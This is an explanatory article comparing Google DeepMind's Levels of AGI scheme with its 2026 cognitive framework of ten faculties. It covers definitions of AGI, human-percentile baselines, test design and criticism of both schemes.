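# Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework for AGI and its earlier Levels of AGI

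## The two papers and what each one says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can do, like reading a contract, learning a new card game, or noticing that a colleague is upset. Many well-known AI systems are narrower, such as a chess program that can beat every living player but do nothing else. People have long disagreed about how well a system must do the full range of tasks to count as AGI.

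Google DeepMind has published two schemes for judging how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) presents the levels scheme, which sorts AI systems into named levels by how well they perform compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents the cognitive framework, which divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, called faculties, and proposes comparing an AI system with people on each one.

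### Why people disagree about AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used wherever "industrial or military operations" would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote him. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the same term without knowing of Gubrud's article, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Legg is an author of both DeepMind papers.

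Definitions have multiplied since, and they would lead a tester to measure quite different things. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan emphasized learning. In his view, an AGI need not start with every skill if it can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues, who reviewed nine such definitions, saw the appeal of the economic one because money can be counted, but they also saw two problems with it. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price. And a system might fall short of the definition because law or custom keeps it from doing a job it is able to do.

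Legg and Goertzel's version avoids both problems but leaves open which tasks count and which people the machine has to match. Whether a system qualifies as AGI depends on the answers. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any written task, in many languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that this breadth mattered but rejected the conclusion, because a model that can write code or do mathematics, but too often gets it wrong, is general without being good enough. They put the same chatbots on the lowest AI level of their own scale. The two sides disagreed about how reliably a system must do a task for it to count, not about what the chatbots could do.

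The threshold matters because people base decisions on it. Companies name AGI as their goal, and some researchers treat it as the point at which extreme risks begin. Burnell and colleagues argue that without an agreed way to measure progress, people underestimate or overhype today's systems, and policymakers have little basis for rules. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

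### Benchmarks, human baselines and percentiles

Both DeepMind schemes define progress by comparison with people, and the comparison works the same way in each.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose an AI system solves 40 of the 50 reasoning puzzles in a benchmark. That score of 80% means little without knowing how hard the puzzles are, so the testers give the same puzzles to ten adults, who solve 21, 26, 29, 33, 35, 38, 41, 43, 46 and 48 of them. Those ten scores are the human baseline. Here, a percentile is the percentage of the baseline group that the system outscores. The system outscores six of the ten adults, so it is at the 60th percentile. The 50th percentile is the median, the middle of the group.

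A percentile gives a score's rank but not its distance from other scores. Solving 42 puzzles would raise the system to the 70th percentile, while solving 39 would leave it at the 60th. The percentile also depends on who took the test. If the ten adults had been logic teachers, and nine had solved more than 40 puzzles and one fewer, the same answers would have put the system at the 10th percentile. Ten people are also far too few for real use. Each person accounts for ten percentage points, and locating the 99th percentile, which appears in both papers, takes at least a hundred people.

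### The 2023 paper: *Levels of AGI*

The levels paper appeared on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, in November 2023 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024, so citations give either year. Its eight authors, all at Google DeepMind, include Meredith Ringel Morris (first author), Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg.

"Levels of AGI" is a position paper, so it argues for a way of seeing a problem and reports no experiment. It aims to give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress, much as the standard levels of driving automation did for engineers and regulators discussing self-driving cars. Its main contribution is a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance has a Level 0 for no AI and five levels above it, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", while generality separates narrow systems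 from general ones. A separate scale describes autonomy, meaning how a person and an AI system divide the work between them.

"Levels of AGI" contains no test. Morris and colleagues fill the grid with example systems, but they call these placements approximate and write that unambiguous classification would require a standardized benchmark. They decline to propose one because, they say, the job is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. This leaves three questions about generality open: which tasks make up the range, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

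*Levels of AGI* was last revised in September 2025. Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", is now "Exceptional", so accounts of the scheme use different names depending on the version they follow. The revision did not update the ratings of actual systems. The paper still rates the leading language models as of September 2023, so those ratings don't represent DeepMind's opinion of the models of 2025 or today.

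### The 2026 paper: *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the second paper, is dated 16 March 2026 and has thirteen authors. Ryan Burnell, a research scientist at DeepMind, is listed first, and the others include Noah Goodman and Matthew Botvinick, both known for work on human cognition. Three of them, Morris, Dafoe and Legg, also co-wrote the levels paper. Google released the new paper itself, and a copy followed on arXiv in May. The arXiv copy keeps the March date but has small changes, such as the removal of a joke about counting the r's in "strawberry".

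Burnell and colleagues start from a complaint about existing tests. Several benchmarks claim to track progress toward AGI, but in the authors' view these leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their remedy has two parts. The first is the list of ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition, which they draw from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The second is a procedure in three stages:

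1. Testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks covering every faculty, using questions that they have kept private so that the system cannot have met the answers in training.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults.
3. They work out, faculty by faculty, what percentage of those adults the system outscores, and set the ten results side by side as a cognitive profile.

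The paper's three profiles are all of hypothetical systems, and much of the material needed to profile real ones did not yet exist when the paper was written. Good benchmarks were available for some areas, such as problem solving and world knowledge, but the paper reports large gaps in others, including attention and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking).

DeepMind invited outsiders to design new tests through a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it on Google's blog on 17 March, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The competition covered the five faculties where they judged the gap in existing tests widest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (planning, self-restraint and mental flexibility) and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April to compete for $200,000 in prizes, made up of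 $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. The announcement gives the paper's subtitle as "A Cognitive Taxonomy", but the paper itself uses "A Cognitive Framework".

### Which ideas belong to which paper

Some press coverage of the March 2026 paper, including in the Greek technology press, described five performance levels and a set of autonomy levels alongside the ten abilities. Both scales come from the 2023 paper. The 2026 paper contains neither, and Burnell and Kelly do not mention levels in their announcement.

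| | Levels scheme (2023) | Cognitive framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Named performance levels | Five, from Emerging to Superhuman, above Level 0 | None |
| Autonomy levels | Six, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent" | None |
| List of faculties | None; examples of abilities a benchmark should cover | Ten |
| Test procedure | None; advice for a future benchmark | Three stages |
| Result for a general system | An overall level | Ten positions relative to people |
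| Systems shown as examples | Real ones, placed by the authors' estimate | Hypothetical ones |

The two papers are easy to confuse because they come from the same laboratory, share three authors, and use some of the same numbers. In the 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues describe several profiles, including a system above the human median on all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile on all ten. "Levels of AGI" also has cut-offs at the 50th and 99th percentiles, where its "Competent" and "Exceptional" levels begin. But Burnell and colleagues present their profiles as examples out of many possible ones, and they don't name them or arrange them as a sequence that every system must pass through.

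The 2026 paper discusses the levels scheme in only one paragraph, in the introduction. Burnell and colleagues call the scheme "a first step" toward precise ways of measuring progress, and describe it as a series of important stages on the path to general intelligence. They credit it with treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct" and with arguing that a system should be both highly capable and highly general. In their description, human ability is the reference point for both performance and generality. The paragraph keeps the ideas that the cognitive framework needs, but leaves out the names of the levels, where each one begins and the scale of autonomy.

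The 2026 paper then says it remains unclear how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities, and offers its framework as a way to find out. So it presents the framework as building on "Levels of AGI". It does not say that the framework replaces the levels scheme, and it gives no rule for converting a profile into a level.

DeepMind's researchers have continued to use the levels. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might come after AGI, took its working definition of AGI from the 2023 scheme's "Competent AGI" level. Legg and Dafoe are also among the report's authors. Its definition of superintelligence is a stricter version of the scale's top level. It requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts, while the 2023 paper required it only to outperform every individual.

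## The levels scheme: performance, generality and six principles

### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine well-known accounts of AGI, or of something close to it, and worked out what each got right and wrong. They built their scheme from the results rather than starting with a theory of intelligence.

The oldest of the nine is the Turing test, in which a person exchanges written messages with an unseen partner and must judge whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues thought it a poor test of AGI, because people are easy to fool and language models could already pass some versions of it. But like Alan Turing, they set aside the question of whether a machine can think, arguing that what it can do is easier to measure and more important for judging its effects.

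The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tasks for a would-be AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues liked that Marcus had paired a definition with a test. They objected that passing all five tasks would not show that a system is an AGI, though failing some might show that it is not. Cooking also requires a robot body, which most definitions of AGI do not require.

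Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. This has the merit of being a long, complicated real-world task, unlike most AI tests. But Morris and colleagues worried about building a system to pursue only profit, since it might do so in ways its makers never intended.

From comparisons like these they drew six principles, which they think any definition of AGI should meet:

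1. Capabilities, not processes: AGI depends on what a system can do, so it need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Generality and performance: an AGI must handle a wide range of tasks and also do them well.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive, but not physical, tasks: an AGI can do without a robot body, but not without abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Potential, not deployment: a system qualifies once it has demonstrated the abilities, even if nobody puts it to work.
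5. Ecological validity: tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even when those are harder to score.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint: a definition should mark stages along the way.

The scheme is a grid with several levels because of two principles, one about generality and performance and one about the path to AGI. The other four concern what a test should measure.

Having several levels also lets Morris and colleagues accommodate definitions that contradict each other. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level. The definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit best at the next level, "Competent AGI", and OpenAI's belongs two levels above that. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match to most older definitions, and they think reaching it may bring rapid social change.

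### The grid

Each row of the grid is a level of performance. The two columns are for generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that level. The examples come from "Levels of AGI" and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
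| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; detectors of abusive comments; language models on short essays and simple code | Competent AGI: none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none in 2023 |
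| 4: Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): none in 2023 |

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. Because people do the work, it can handle a wide range of tasks, so the scheme lists it as general but not as AI.

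"Skilled adults" are people who already have the relevant skill, such as fluent English speakers for a writing task. A Competent system performs at least as well as 50% of them, an Expert system at least as well as 90%, an Exceptional system at least as well as 99%, and a Superhuman system at least as well as all of them. The Emerging level runs from the ability of an unskilled person to just below that of the median skilled adult, so a system can improve a great deal without leaving it.

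AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is an example of a narrow system at Level 5, the highest level. It does only this one task, but does it better than the world's leading scientists. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence, able to do a wide range of tasks better than any person. Morris and colleagues add that it might also do things no human can do at all, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. Any system with such a skill outperforms all humans at it by definition.

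Some of the placements are loose. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, is at the Expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But Expert performance means matching the 90th percentile of adults who can draw, which is a far higher standard. The placement would need a proper comparison with illustrators before anyone relied on it. DALL-E 2 missed the next level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled lettering.

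### How a general system gets its level

A narrow system's level is its performance on the one task, or few tasks, it does. A general system does better on some tasks than others, so Morris and colleagues give it a level only if it performs at that level or above on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI, for example, has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. It may fall short on a few, and being Expert or even Superhuman on a few others does not raise its overall level.

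In September 2023 they applied this rule to the leading language models of the time, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. They judged these models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The models were therefore Emerging AGI overall, and would become Competent AGI once they reached the Competent level on a broad enough set of tasks. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024), a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, rated their strengths slightly higher, with Expert performance on some narrow tasks.

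Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made these ratings without systematic testing. In the preprint of *Levels of AGI*, they say they relied on published descriptions of the systems and their own experience of using them. The grid includes Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023, so they must have added to it after the first version.

Morris and colleagues recommended that developers report a model's mix of levels, as well as its overall level, in its model card, the document that describes its abilities and limits. The card for a 2023 chatbot might have listed its overall level as "Emerging AGI" but rated it Competent at essay writing and simple coding. A reader could then see that the chatbot was a reasonable choice for drafting a letter but risky for checking facts.

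### What the scheme leaves open

Applying the rule to a real system requires deciding how many tasks count as "most", which Morris and colleagues leave open. In one place they write of passing "the majority" of a benchmark. In another they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They hesitate to set a figure and mention 90% only as an example.

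The choice can change the result by two levels. Suppose a system is tested on a benchmark of 100 tasks. It reaches at least the 90th percentile on 60 tasks, falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles on 32, and does only slightly better than an unskilled person on the last 8.

| Share of tasks required | Tasks needed | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | Expert AGI (60 tasks at the Expert level or above) |
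| 90% | 90 | Competent AGI (92 tasks at the Competent level or above) |
| 95% | 95 | Emerging AGI (all 100 tasks at the Emerging level or above) |

The system has the same abilities in every row. Only the meaning of "most" has changed.

Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong in the benchmark. They want it to cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, understanding other people and oneself, learning new skills, and creativity, but they give these only as examples. The choice of tasks matters as much as the required share. If a 2023 benchmark had consisted mostly of short essays and simple programs, the chatbots of the time could have been rated Competent AGI, while one with more mathematics and factual questions would have kept them at Emerging.

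It is also unclear whether a system must pass certain tasks to qualify for a level of AGI, however well it does on others. In their principles, Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, "key prerequisites" for generality. That sounds like a requirement, but they later ask whether such tasks should be compulsory and do not answer. If they are not, a system could fail every test of learning and still be a Competent AGI by doing well enough on other tasks. That would be odd, because Morris and colleagues include learning on the grounds that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. They also suspect that a system able to learn new skills would reach the next level faster.

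### Why there is no benchmark

A benchmark could have settled these questions, but Morris and colleagues did not publish one, partly for practical reasons. They also saw that any fixed set of tasks would be incomplete, even with more time and collaborators, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do.

They proposed a "living benchmark" instead, with an agreed procedure for inventing and adding tasks. With such a benchmark, it is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. Finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately is enough to rule it out. Showing that it has reached the level requires testers to give it the whole benchmark, along with new tasks of their own, and see it pass most of them. It might still fail some task that nobody had tried, but Morris and colleagues accept this because, after enough testing,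 any remaining failures should be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

A living benchmark would also guard against developers training a system to do well on known questions, which they can do with a fixed test. But it would make comparisons over time harder. If a system passes 92% of the tasks in one year and its successor passes 88% of a harder set the next, the scores alone do not show which is better. Testers would have to run both systems on the same version. They would also have to recruit people to do each new task, since the levels depend on human percentiles.

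Morris and colleagues suggest drawing on HELM and BIG-bench, two large existing collections of tests for language models. They might also use psychological tests designed for people, after checking that these measure the same thing in a machine. They also want open-ended and interactive tasks, where a person may have to judge the result. Such tasks are slow and expensive to score, but the authors expect them to resemble real work more closely than tests with an answer key.

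### What changed between versions

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" without changing its threshold or examples. In a footnote to the September 2025 revision, they explain that the new name better captures the level of ability. They credit it to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues limited their work to Exceptional AGI, meaning systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later.

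Comparing the 2025 text with the preprint as it stood in January 2024 turns up some smaller differences:

- In the preprint, the third principle was "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks". The newer heading adds "but not Physical", although the explanation beneath it is almost unchanged.
- The newer text has an extra passage on metacognition. It recommends that a benchmark test whether a system can learn new skills, whether it knows when to ask for help, and whether it can work out what other people think and want. It does not say that a system must pass these tests to reach a given level, so the question of compulsory tasks remains open.
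- Morris and colleagues originally wrote that fully self-driving cars would probably be Superhuman narrow AI, and conceded in a footnote that Level 4 was arguable. They now write "Level 4 or 5" in the main text.

The other percentiles and the "most tasks" rule are the same in both versions.

### Criticism of the scheme

The missing test drew criticism from the start. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the paper didn't specify the tasks, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish human skill for comparison. Morris told the magazine that people appreciated having a "very practical, empirical definition", and that choosing the right tasks was "an active area of research". That answer is fair, since Morris had said openly that the benchmark was still to come. But the definition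 was hardly empirical in 2023, because nobody could yet use it to test a system.

The problem remained in June 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, gives the scheme high marks for treating generality as a separate dimension but only partial marks for testability. It also raises the question of who may change the scheme, since there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks and those decisions are left to someone's discretion. When the scheme's authors renamed Level 4, the change was harmless because it affected only a word, but they could change a percentile threshold in the same way.

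Other critics objected to the values behind the scheme. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argued that no definition of AGI can be a neutral common language, because each one depends on a view of which abilities are worth having. They found such views in the levels paper. *Levels of AGI* rejects economic value as the sole measure on the grounds that other kinds of value matter too. It also faults Suleyman's money-making test for its risks, although avoiding risk is not one of its six principles. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard these choices as mistakes, but they want researchers to state them openly and to involve people other than AI experts in making them. The principle of ecological validity partly meets the first demand, since it states that tests should reflect what people value, including social and artistic value. It does not specify which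 people, though people may well disagree about what is valuable.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were also suspicious of the comparison with self-driving cars. They cite Hopkins and Schwanen, who argued that the levels of driving automation, which were supposed only to make communication clearer, had promoted a single expert-led vision of the future of transport. Levels of AGI might do the same for AI. Although Morris and colleagues say that people may sensibly choose less autonomous AI even when more is possible, a numbered scale from Emerging to Superhuman makes it natural to see every step up as progress.

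Their complaint about physical tasks is harder to answer. They call the exclusion of these tasks "unexplained" and see no reason why cooking a meal should be harder to define or test than writing an essay. "Unexplained" is slightly unfair, because Morris and colleagues do say that most definitions of AGI leave physical tasks out and that robots lag behind other AI. But the slow progress of robots shows only that including physical tasks would make AGI harder to reach, not that these tasks have no place in general intelligence. The 2025 text makes the exclusion more explicit but adds no new argument for it, and does not cite Blili-Hamelin and colleagues.

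According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued in 2025 that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, based on how broad a range of tasks they have mastered. The grid does have five levels of performance above zero but only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Suppose two systems can do every task at least as well as an unskilled person, but one also matches the median skilled adult on 5% of tasks and the other on 45%. If reaching a level requires more than half of the tasks, both are Emerging AGI, although the second has almost reached Competent AGI. A detailed model card would show the difference, but someone would first have to decide which tasks to count.

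## The ten faculties and the question of what counts as general

Morris and colleagues wanted a general system to do most cognitive tasks well, but they did not list the tasks and doubted that anyone could. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists abilities instead. People use a limited set of abilities to do an endless variety of tasks. Reading a contract, planning a holiday and comforting a friend have little in common, but all require memory. If testers can measure the abilities, they don't have to think of every task in advance.

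The list comes from research on people, including experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Patient studies are useful because an injury may destroy one ability and spare another, which suggests that the two are separate. In 1980, for example, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could learn and retain the skill of reading mirror-reversed words, although they had trouble remembering the words they had read. Burnell and colleagues cite that study when they distinguish learning a skill through practice from learning facts.

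### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues describe eight of the ten faculties as the basic building blocks of human cognition. They call the other two, problem solving and social cognition, composite because each combines several of the eight. They list more specific abilities under every faculty, some of which are in the table.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples of specific abilities |
|---|---|---|
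| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses | Judging distance, following a video, telling two speakers apart, understanding a text |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing grammatical sentences, speaking expressively, using a mouse and keyboard, moving a body |
| Attention | Focusing on some information and not other information | Staying focused over time, ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
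| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming a concept, learning from rewards, learning by watching others, learning a language |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts, recalling the order of events, remembering to buy milk once in the shop, discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, generalizing from examples, finding the likeliest explanation, analogy, arithmetic |
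| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing a mistake, changing a way of studying |
| Executive functions | Organizing thought and action around a goal | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains | Solving an unfamiliar pattern puzzle, designing an algorithm, predicting how objects will fall, forming a scientific hypothesis |
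| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Reading a facial expression, working out what someone believes, negotiating, persuading, deceiving |

The framework separates learning, which is acquiring information, from memory, which is retaining it. Suppose a country moves its capital. A system that reads the news but still names the old capital has failed to learn, while one that names the new capital on Monday but has lost it by Friday has a memory failure. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, belongs to executive functions despite its name, because it also draws on attention and sometimes reasoning.

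Generation covers only how well a system carries out an action, not how well it chooses one. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with a tennis player who knows the best shot to play but can't hit it. That player would do badly on generation but could still do well on planning.

Perception in the taxonomy includes an ability that people lack, which is receiving text directly as data. People can take in text only through another sense, usually by seeing the letters or feeling braille. The taxonomy includes this ability because so much of what language models do depends on it. Burnell and colleagues suggest, as a minimum standard, that an AGI should understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

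The composite faculties combine others. To find out why their electricity bill has doubled, for example, someone has to read the bill (perception), recall which appliances use the most power (memory), split the question into higher prices and higher use, decide what to compare first (planning, an executive function), and do the arithmetic (reasoning). A system may be good at each of these and still fail to combine them, so the composite faculties need their own tests. Because the faculties overlap, a system that plans badly will probably score low on both executive functions and problem solving, and a reader could mistake one weakness for two.

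### What the tests must be like

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks that testers give to the AI system and to people.

Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. This is difficult because no task uses a single ability. In a common test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, a girl in a short story puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and somebody moves the ball to a box. The system has to say where she will look for it. It might answer wrongly because it doesn't grasp that she has a false belief, or because it lost track of the story. Testers can separate the two by also asking where the ball is now. A system that gets only this second question right has followed the story, so it probably failed at theory of mind.

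The tasks should also be held out, meaning kept private, because even a system that has seen only a strategy for finding the answers may do well without having the ability. Outsiders can't inspect private tasks, so it helps that the framework also requires an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

Tasks should vary in difficulty. Some puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI, and a test without them would make AI look better than it is. Other tasks should be hard for people too. If nearly every adult got full marks on a memory test, a system with an exceptional memory could only tie with them.

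Finally, Burnell and colleagues ask for several tasks per faculty in a mix of formats, for example multiple-choice questions with open answers and text with images, because small changes in presentation can alter a score a great deal. They cite a 1985 study by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, which showed that people do much better on a logic puzzle when its rule makes sense as a permission, such as needing a vaccination to enter a country, than when a rule with the same logic seems arbitrary. They also cite a later study by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, which found that the content of a problem affects language models in a similar way.

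### What moved out of metacognition

Both papers treat metacognition as important but define it differently. In 2023 Morris and colleagues used the word for a broad group of abilities that help a system cope with new situations and work with people. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues used it only for a system's knowledge and management of its own thinking.

| Ability | Where the 2023 paper puts it | Where the 2026 paper puts it |
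|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills | Metacognition | Learning, a separate faculty |
| Choosing a good way to learn | Metacognition, as part of learning new skills | Metacognition |
| Judging how likely one is to succeed | Metacognition, as part of knowing when to ask for help | Metacognition |
| Knowing when to ask for help | Metacognition | No entry of its own; the closest are under metacognition |
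| Theory of mind | Metacognition, with a note that some researchers call it social cognition | Social cognition |

The narrower 2026 definition of metacognition is closer to standard usage in psychology, where the word has referred to knowledge about one's own thinking since John Flavell's work in the 1970s. It also makes scores easier to interpret. For example, an assistant that answers tax questions might be right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, and pass the hardest cases to an accountant, but be unable to learn to fill in a new form however often someone shows it. Under the 2026 definitions, this assistant is good at metacognition and bad at learning. The 2023 definition counts learning as part of metacognition, so a single metacognition score would hide the difference.

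The 2026 taxonomy leaves out asking for help. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues wanted a benchmark to test for this directly, because they considered it necessary for safe cooperation with people. The taxonomy does cover whether an assistant knows that it is unsure, but the assistant also has to recognize that a person could help and then decide to interrupt them. A tester working only from the 2026 list could measure the assistant's confidence and never check whether it asks anyone for help.

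Morris and colleagues left open whether a general system must be able to learn. The 2026 framework partly answers this by making learning a faculty with its own score, so a system can't make up for failing to learn by knowing many facts. Burnell and colleagues also write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. All ten faculties are therefore necessary for matching it, although they set no pass mark and don't say which abilities within a faculty a system could do without.

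### Physical tasks

Morris and colleagues did not require an AGI to do physical tasks, but they thought the ability to do them would make a system more general. They also allowed that a machine might need a body to learn certain things about the world. In that case, a body would be a means of building an AGI but still not part of the definition.

The 2026 position is less clear. Burnell and colleagues list motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", under generation, next to computer control and tool use. They write that "a generally intelligent system should be expected to exhibit" the specific abilities they list. Read literally, this means an AGI should be able to move a body, which contradicts the 2023 paper.

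Other parts of the paper suggest that a system doesn't need physical abilities to count as general. Burnell and colleagues describe it throughout as a framework for cognitive abilities. In a footnote on perception, they write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and they leave out touch, smell and temperature for now, though they think these would help a machine that cooks or works in a factory. It would be odd to require a system to lift objects but not to feel them. However, they make no such exception for outputs, and they don't mention the 2023 rule about physical tasks.

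Including motor control could change a system's result. Suppose testers measure generation with four equally weighted sets of tasks, on writing, speech, computer control and motor control, each marked out of 100. A chatbot without a body scores 90 on each of the first three and 0 on motor control, so it averages 67.5. Without the motor tasks, it averages 90. If the median adult averages 75 either way, the chatbot is below the median on generation when the motor tasks are included and well above it when they are not.

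Other frameworks are more explicit about how they treat physical and sensory abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory categories that appear in a version of that model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but groups sensory and motor abilities separately from cognitive ones. DeepMind could similarly report motor control separately from the rest of generation. Readers could then see what a robot can do, and a chatbot would not be marked down for lacking motor control.

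### Whether a system needs all ten

Burnell and colleagues include each of the ten faculties because, they write, a system with a significant weakness in any one of them is likely to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For instance, a system that can't plan would struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding would handle complicated social situations badly.

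Burnell and colleagues present the list of faculties as a hypothesis and the whole taxonomy as a starting point, and they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real work. They also think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, though they don't say which. Attention may be one. They say it is critical when a system has limited resources, and people can process only a little at a time, so people have to select what to focus on. A machine that could examine every line of a long report equally closely might have less need to select. It could then do badly on a test of selective attention and still find an error in the report.

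Testing the hypothesis would require scoring many systems on both the faculties and real jobs. Researchers could take two systems that scored similarly on everything except planning and ask both to organize a conference. If the worse planner did just as well, either planning mattered less than expected or the planning test measured something else. Nobody could do this when the paper came out, because good tests for several faculties did not exist.

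Even if the hypothesis is right, failing at some common tasks does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. A blind person can't do some things that most people can, such as describing a photograph, and is no less generally intelligent for it. Such failures do show that the system can't replace a typical person everywhere, which matters to an employer but is a different question. The paper accepts this point for the senses in its footnote on perception. Whether it also holds for a system with almost no social understanding, or one that can't learn anything new, depends on how much of general intelligence those faculties make up, and people disagree about that.

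### The choice of ten

The science of human cognition does not by itself lead to DeepMind's ten faculties, and other researchers who draw on it have divided cognition differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also have ten categories, but theirs include reading and writing, mathematics, and speed, with no separate category for metacognition or social cognition. They define AGI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that they think cover too little of human cognition. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which also draws on human cognition, lists 14 domains and 91 more specific skills, arranged in three layers from simple to complex.

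The choice of faculties matters because each one appears separately in the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a category, so a slow system loses points. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is important, and give the example of a self-driving car that must spot a hazard in time. But they leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it alongside every faculty.

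Creativity isn't one of the ten faculties either, although Morris and colleagues had wanted a benchmark to cover it. Burnell and colleagues argue that creativity is hard to score objectively because people can't agree on what makes a new idea good. They cover some of the abilities it requires, such as switching between ways of thinking, under other faculties. This is reasonable for a test designer, but a system could do well on all of these abilities and still write dull stories.

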